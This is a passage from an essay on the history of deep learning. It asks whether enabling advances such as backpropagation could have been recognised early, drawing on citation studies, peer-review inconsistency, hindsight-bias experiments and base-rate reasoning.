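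Very high scores were rare, but scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers, scored 3,978 and "awoke" in 2002. The paper that introduced the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to approximate probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly, also had one of the highest scores in its field. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This fits the idea that a paper often gets little attention until people in another field need it.

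However, a paper that is rarely cited for years and then cited often does not always contain a neglected idea. Statisticians used principal component analysis for decades before 2002 but usually cited later accounts of it. Looking for late surges in citations can also miss work that was neglected. Rumelhart's group rediscovered backpropagation without citing Linnainmaa's earlier thesis, so the method's success brought the thesis little attention at the time.

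Most old papers that nobody cites will remain uncited, so long neglect is not itself a sign of hidden value. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarises his earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper's chance of later attracting attention falls steeply the longer it has been neglected.

### Credit for the wrong component

Even people who backed deep learning were often wrong about which part of it mattered. Layer-by-layer pre-training got too much credit after 2006, and so did other components. LeCun says in Deep Dojo that several additions his group devised let their networks come close to the best rival systems on small datasets, but that these were all "rendered moot" by large networks, fast computers and plenty of data.

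In 2011, Andrew Saxe and colleagues at Stanford found that certain convolutional networks came close to the best available results with random weights instead of learned features. This could have misled a reasonable reader into thinking that performance came mostly from the network's layout and that learning features hardly mattered. The following year, AlexNet, which learned all its features by backpropagation, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

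Much of the Nobel committee's explanation for Hinton's prize concerned Boltzmann machines, which are closely connected to physics but aren't used in today's language models. If the aim was to honour the most useful technique, backpropagation had a stronger claim, although a prize for it would have been hard to award because so many people had discovered it.

### Rivals that looked just as good

Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were the obvious success of the 1980s. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation worked out which parts each customer's computer needed, and reportedly saved the company about $40 million a year. Japan's government funded a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers for logic programs. Neither expert systems nor the Japanese project led to general intelligence, though Liu's judgement that neither came to anything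 is harsh on software that paid for itself. In 1986, anyone who compared expert systems with a neural network that had learned two family trees had good reason to prefer the expert systems.

Hinton recalls that rival methods of the 1990s, such as support vector machines, were easier for a novice to use than neural networks and did as well or better on many problems. According to Simard and colleagues, people thought that training a neural network took "arcane black magic". Simard's group tried to show that a simple network could set a record without special tricks, but by then many researchers had turned to other methods.

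Capsule networks in 2017 were in much the same position as backpropagation in the late 1980s, which shows how hard it is even for experts to recognise an enabling advance. Capsule networks had Hinton's backing and an excellent error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits, but they had little success on harder images and were poorly suited to existing hardware.

Peer reviewers, who are supposed to help identify promising work, often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees assess the same 166 papers. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of them. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, but only 22 were the same, so a different committee would have changed about half the programme. Random choices would have matched on about a quarter of the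 accepted papers.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accepted papers all score fairly high, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. But scores did predict citations among the rejected papers, so reviewers could recognise weak research better than they could pick out the most influential.

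The same conference rejected a paper on distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Google's Jeff Dean, who co-wrote the paper, said it was turned down as "unlikely to have significant impact", according to Blockchain.News' *AI Model Distillation* (2025). Distillation is now a standard way to make large models cheaper to run.

### Why the outcome looks obvious now

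People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) describes a 1975 experiment in which students read a short account of a little-known event with four possible outcomes, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn the result. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and this outcome was different for each group. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

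Students who read that the British had won gave a British victory a probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who did not know the result. Across four events and 24 comparisons, an outcome always seemed more likely to those who had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and its odds roughly doubled. The effect was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

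If a sensible observer in 1995 would have given deep learning a 10% chance of leading AI by 2020, hindsight bias that doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 would raise this to about 18%. A bias of that size makes a surprising outcome seem less surprising, but not inevitable. More troublesome, knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One set of students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 5.78 if they had read of a British victory and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha one. Similarly, the MNIST record of 2003 now looks like an early warning, but at the time it was one good result among many.

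Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of repeated studies, lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, and one success, from 2021. The successful study had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Evidence for hindsight bias also comes from beyond this experiment. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on it, with findings from many countries and age groups.

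In a related 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, people who read that a study had produced a certain finding were more confident that it would recur than people who had only imagined that finding. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one successful replication, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to explain how the study could have turned out differently. Historians of AI could try the same exercise by writing a plausible account of how support vector machines won. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff worries that people who see the past as free of surprises will be unprepared for future ones.

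### Signs that might have helped

One possible sign of an enabling advance is that it works on many different tasks. In slides for a computer vision conference, LeCun (2013) traced how learned features replaced hand-designed ones in handwriting recognition from the late 1980s, speech around 2010 and object recognition by 2012. This breadth is impressive, but most of the evidence for it arrived only when deep learning was already overtaking other methods. Supporters of rival methods could also claim generality. Papert noted in 1988 that Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, thought a type of rule-based program could express all knowledge. Papert considered the search for any universal mechanism a mistake.

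Steady improvement with more computation is probably the best-known sign of an enabling advance. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that could use more computation eventually outperformed these programs. Sutton singled out search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation increases.

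This lesson distinguishes neural networks from some of their rivals. A standard support vector machine compares training examples in pairs, so going from 10,000 examples to a million raises the number of comparisons 10,000-fold. For a neural network, the same increase makes one pass through the data take only 100 times as much computation. Anyone could have calculated this in 2000. But steady improvement on one task doesn't show that a method is general. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson found that looking one move further ahead could make his chess program about 200 rating points stronger. Chess programs kept improving with faster computers until one beat the world champion in 1997, but that program could only play chess. Sutton also wrote after deep learning had succeeded, so his examples are mostly methods that succeeded. A fair test would also include methods that used huge amounts of computation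 and achieved little.

A third possible sign of an enabling advance is that the method needs less engineering by hand. In 2000 this sign was ambiguous. Neural networks could learn their own features, but people had to choose the number of layers, the step size and the starting weights carefully. Support vector machines had fewer settings to adjust but usually needed hand-designed features.

Independent rediscovery suggests that an idea is natural and that several fields need it. Backpropagation is a strong example, and Bayesian networks also had several inventors. But historians look much harder for earlier discoverers of ideas that succeeded. Griewank, for example, phoned Linnainmaa because backpropagation had become important. Nobody knows how many people independently invented techniques that failed.

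### The base-rate problem

Even a good sign misleads if enabling advances are rare, for the same reason that a fairly reliable burglar alarm is usually a false alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one new idea in 100 is an enabler, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of enablers and 10% of other ideas. Out of 10,000 ideas:

- 100 are enablers, and 80 of them show the sign.
- 9,900 are not, and 990 of them show the sign.

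Only 80 of the 1,070 ideas with the sign, about 7.5%, are enablers. A researcher who dismisses all 1,070 will be right more than nine times out of ten but will miss every enabler.

Several independent signs would identify an enabling advance much more reliably than one. Each would multiply the odds by 80/10 = 8, raising them from 1:99 to 8:99 after one sign, 64:99 after two (a probability of 39%) and 512:99 after three (84%). But the proposed signs overlap. A method that needs little hand-engineering is easier to apply to many tasks, so an observer who has seen one of these signs learns less from seeing the other.

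A probability of 7.5% can justify funding an idea even though it is too low to justify a confident prediction. Someone who funded all 1,070 ideas would back about 13 for each enabler, which is worthwhile if early research is cheap and success is very valuable. Neural networks survived their unpopular years in roughly this way, on modest grants to a few groups.

### Whether the early believers had method or luck

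Some people expected neural networks to succeed. Hinton says in Deep Dojo that he, LeCun and Bengio "all knew they were ultimately going to be the answer". He said this after neural networks had succeeded, and hindsight bias also affects people's memories of their own opinions. But the three had acted on that belief for decades, even though it did some harm to their careers.

Their reasons varied in quality. Hinton based his largely on the brain. He became interested as a schoolboy in the 1960s, when a friend told him that memories might be spread across the brain as an image is spread across a hologram, so that damage blurs the whole picture without removing any one part. Papert used the same comparison in 1988, but more cautiously. He argued that holograms prove information can be stored this way, but that only detailed investigation can show whether it works for a given problem, and with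 what drawbacks.

Bengio made a stronger argument by trying to show mathematically that the popular alternatives could not solve the ambitious problems he cared about. In 2005 he and two colleagues proved that a common type of support vector machine must store at least 2^(*d* − 1) training examples to compute the parity of *d* inputs, which is more than 500,000 for just 20 inputs. Such a machine classifies each new case by its similarity to stored ones, but changing a single input always reverses the parity, so the most similar cases have the opposite parity. This was a good reason to look for deeper methods, years before AlexNet. It did not establish that deep networks would succeed, since backpropagation also has great trouble learning parity over many inputs.

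The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on hardware. He argued in 1976 that AI lacked raw computing power more than anything else, and in 1998 he predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. The prediction has held up well as a guide to when AI would take off, but it didn't specify which algorithm would benefit.

Others were just as committed to ideas that have not worked out. Douglas Lenat, for example, spent nearly four decades from 1984 leading Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as millions of logical rules. If 30 small groups each commit to a different unfashionable approach and one succeeds, its members will look far-sighted even if all 30 chose at random.

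The believers' record on details suggests that luck played a large part. Hinton at first preferred Boltzmann machines to backpropagation, then expected pre-training to remain useful, and in 2017 wanted to abandon backpropagation. He was often wrong about the means, though right about the general direction. His group gathered evidence along the way, including the speech results of 2009, so it had better grounds for confidence by then than in 1990. Bengio's analysis of the weaknesses of rival approaches and Moravec's extrapolation of hardware trends seem to count as methods, but nobody had a method that could have picked out backpropagation in 1970 or predicted that its breakthrough would come in 2012.

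Forecasting has become more systematic since then, at least for methods that already work. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from much smaller models, some trained with only a ten-thousandth of the computation. Such a forecast needs a working method and several measurements of how it improves with scale, and an idea at the stage backpropagation had reached in 1970 has neither.
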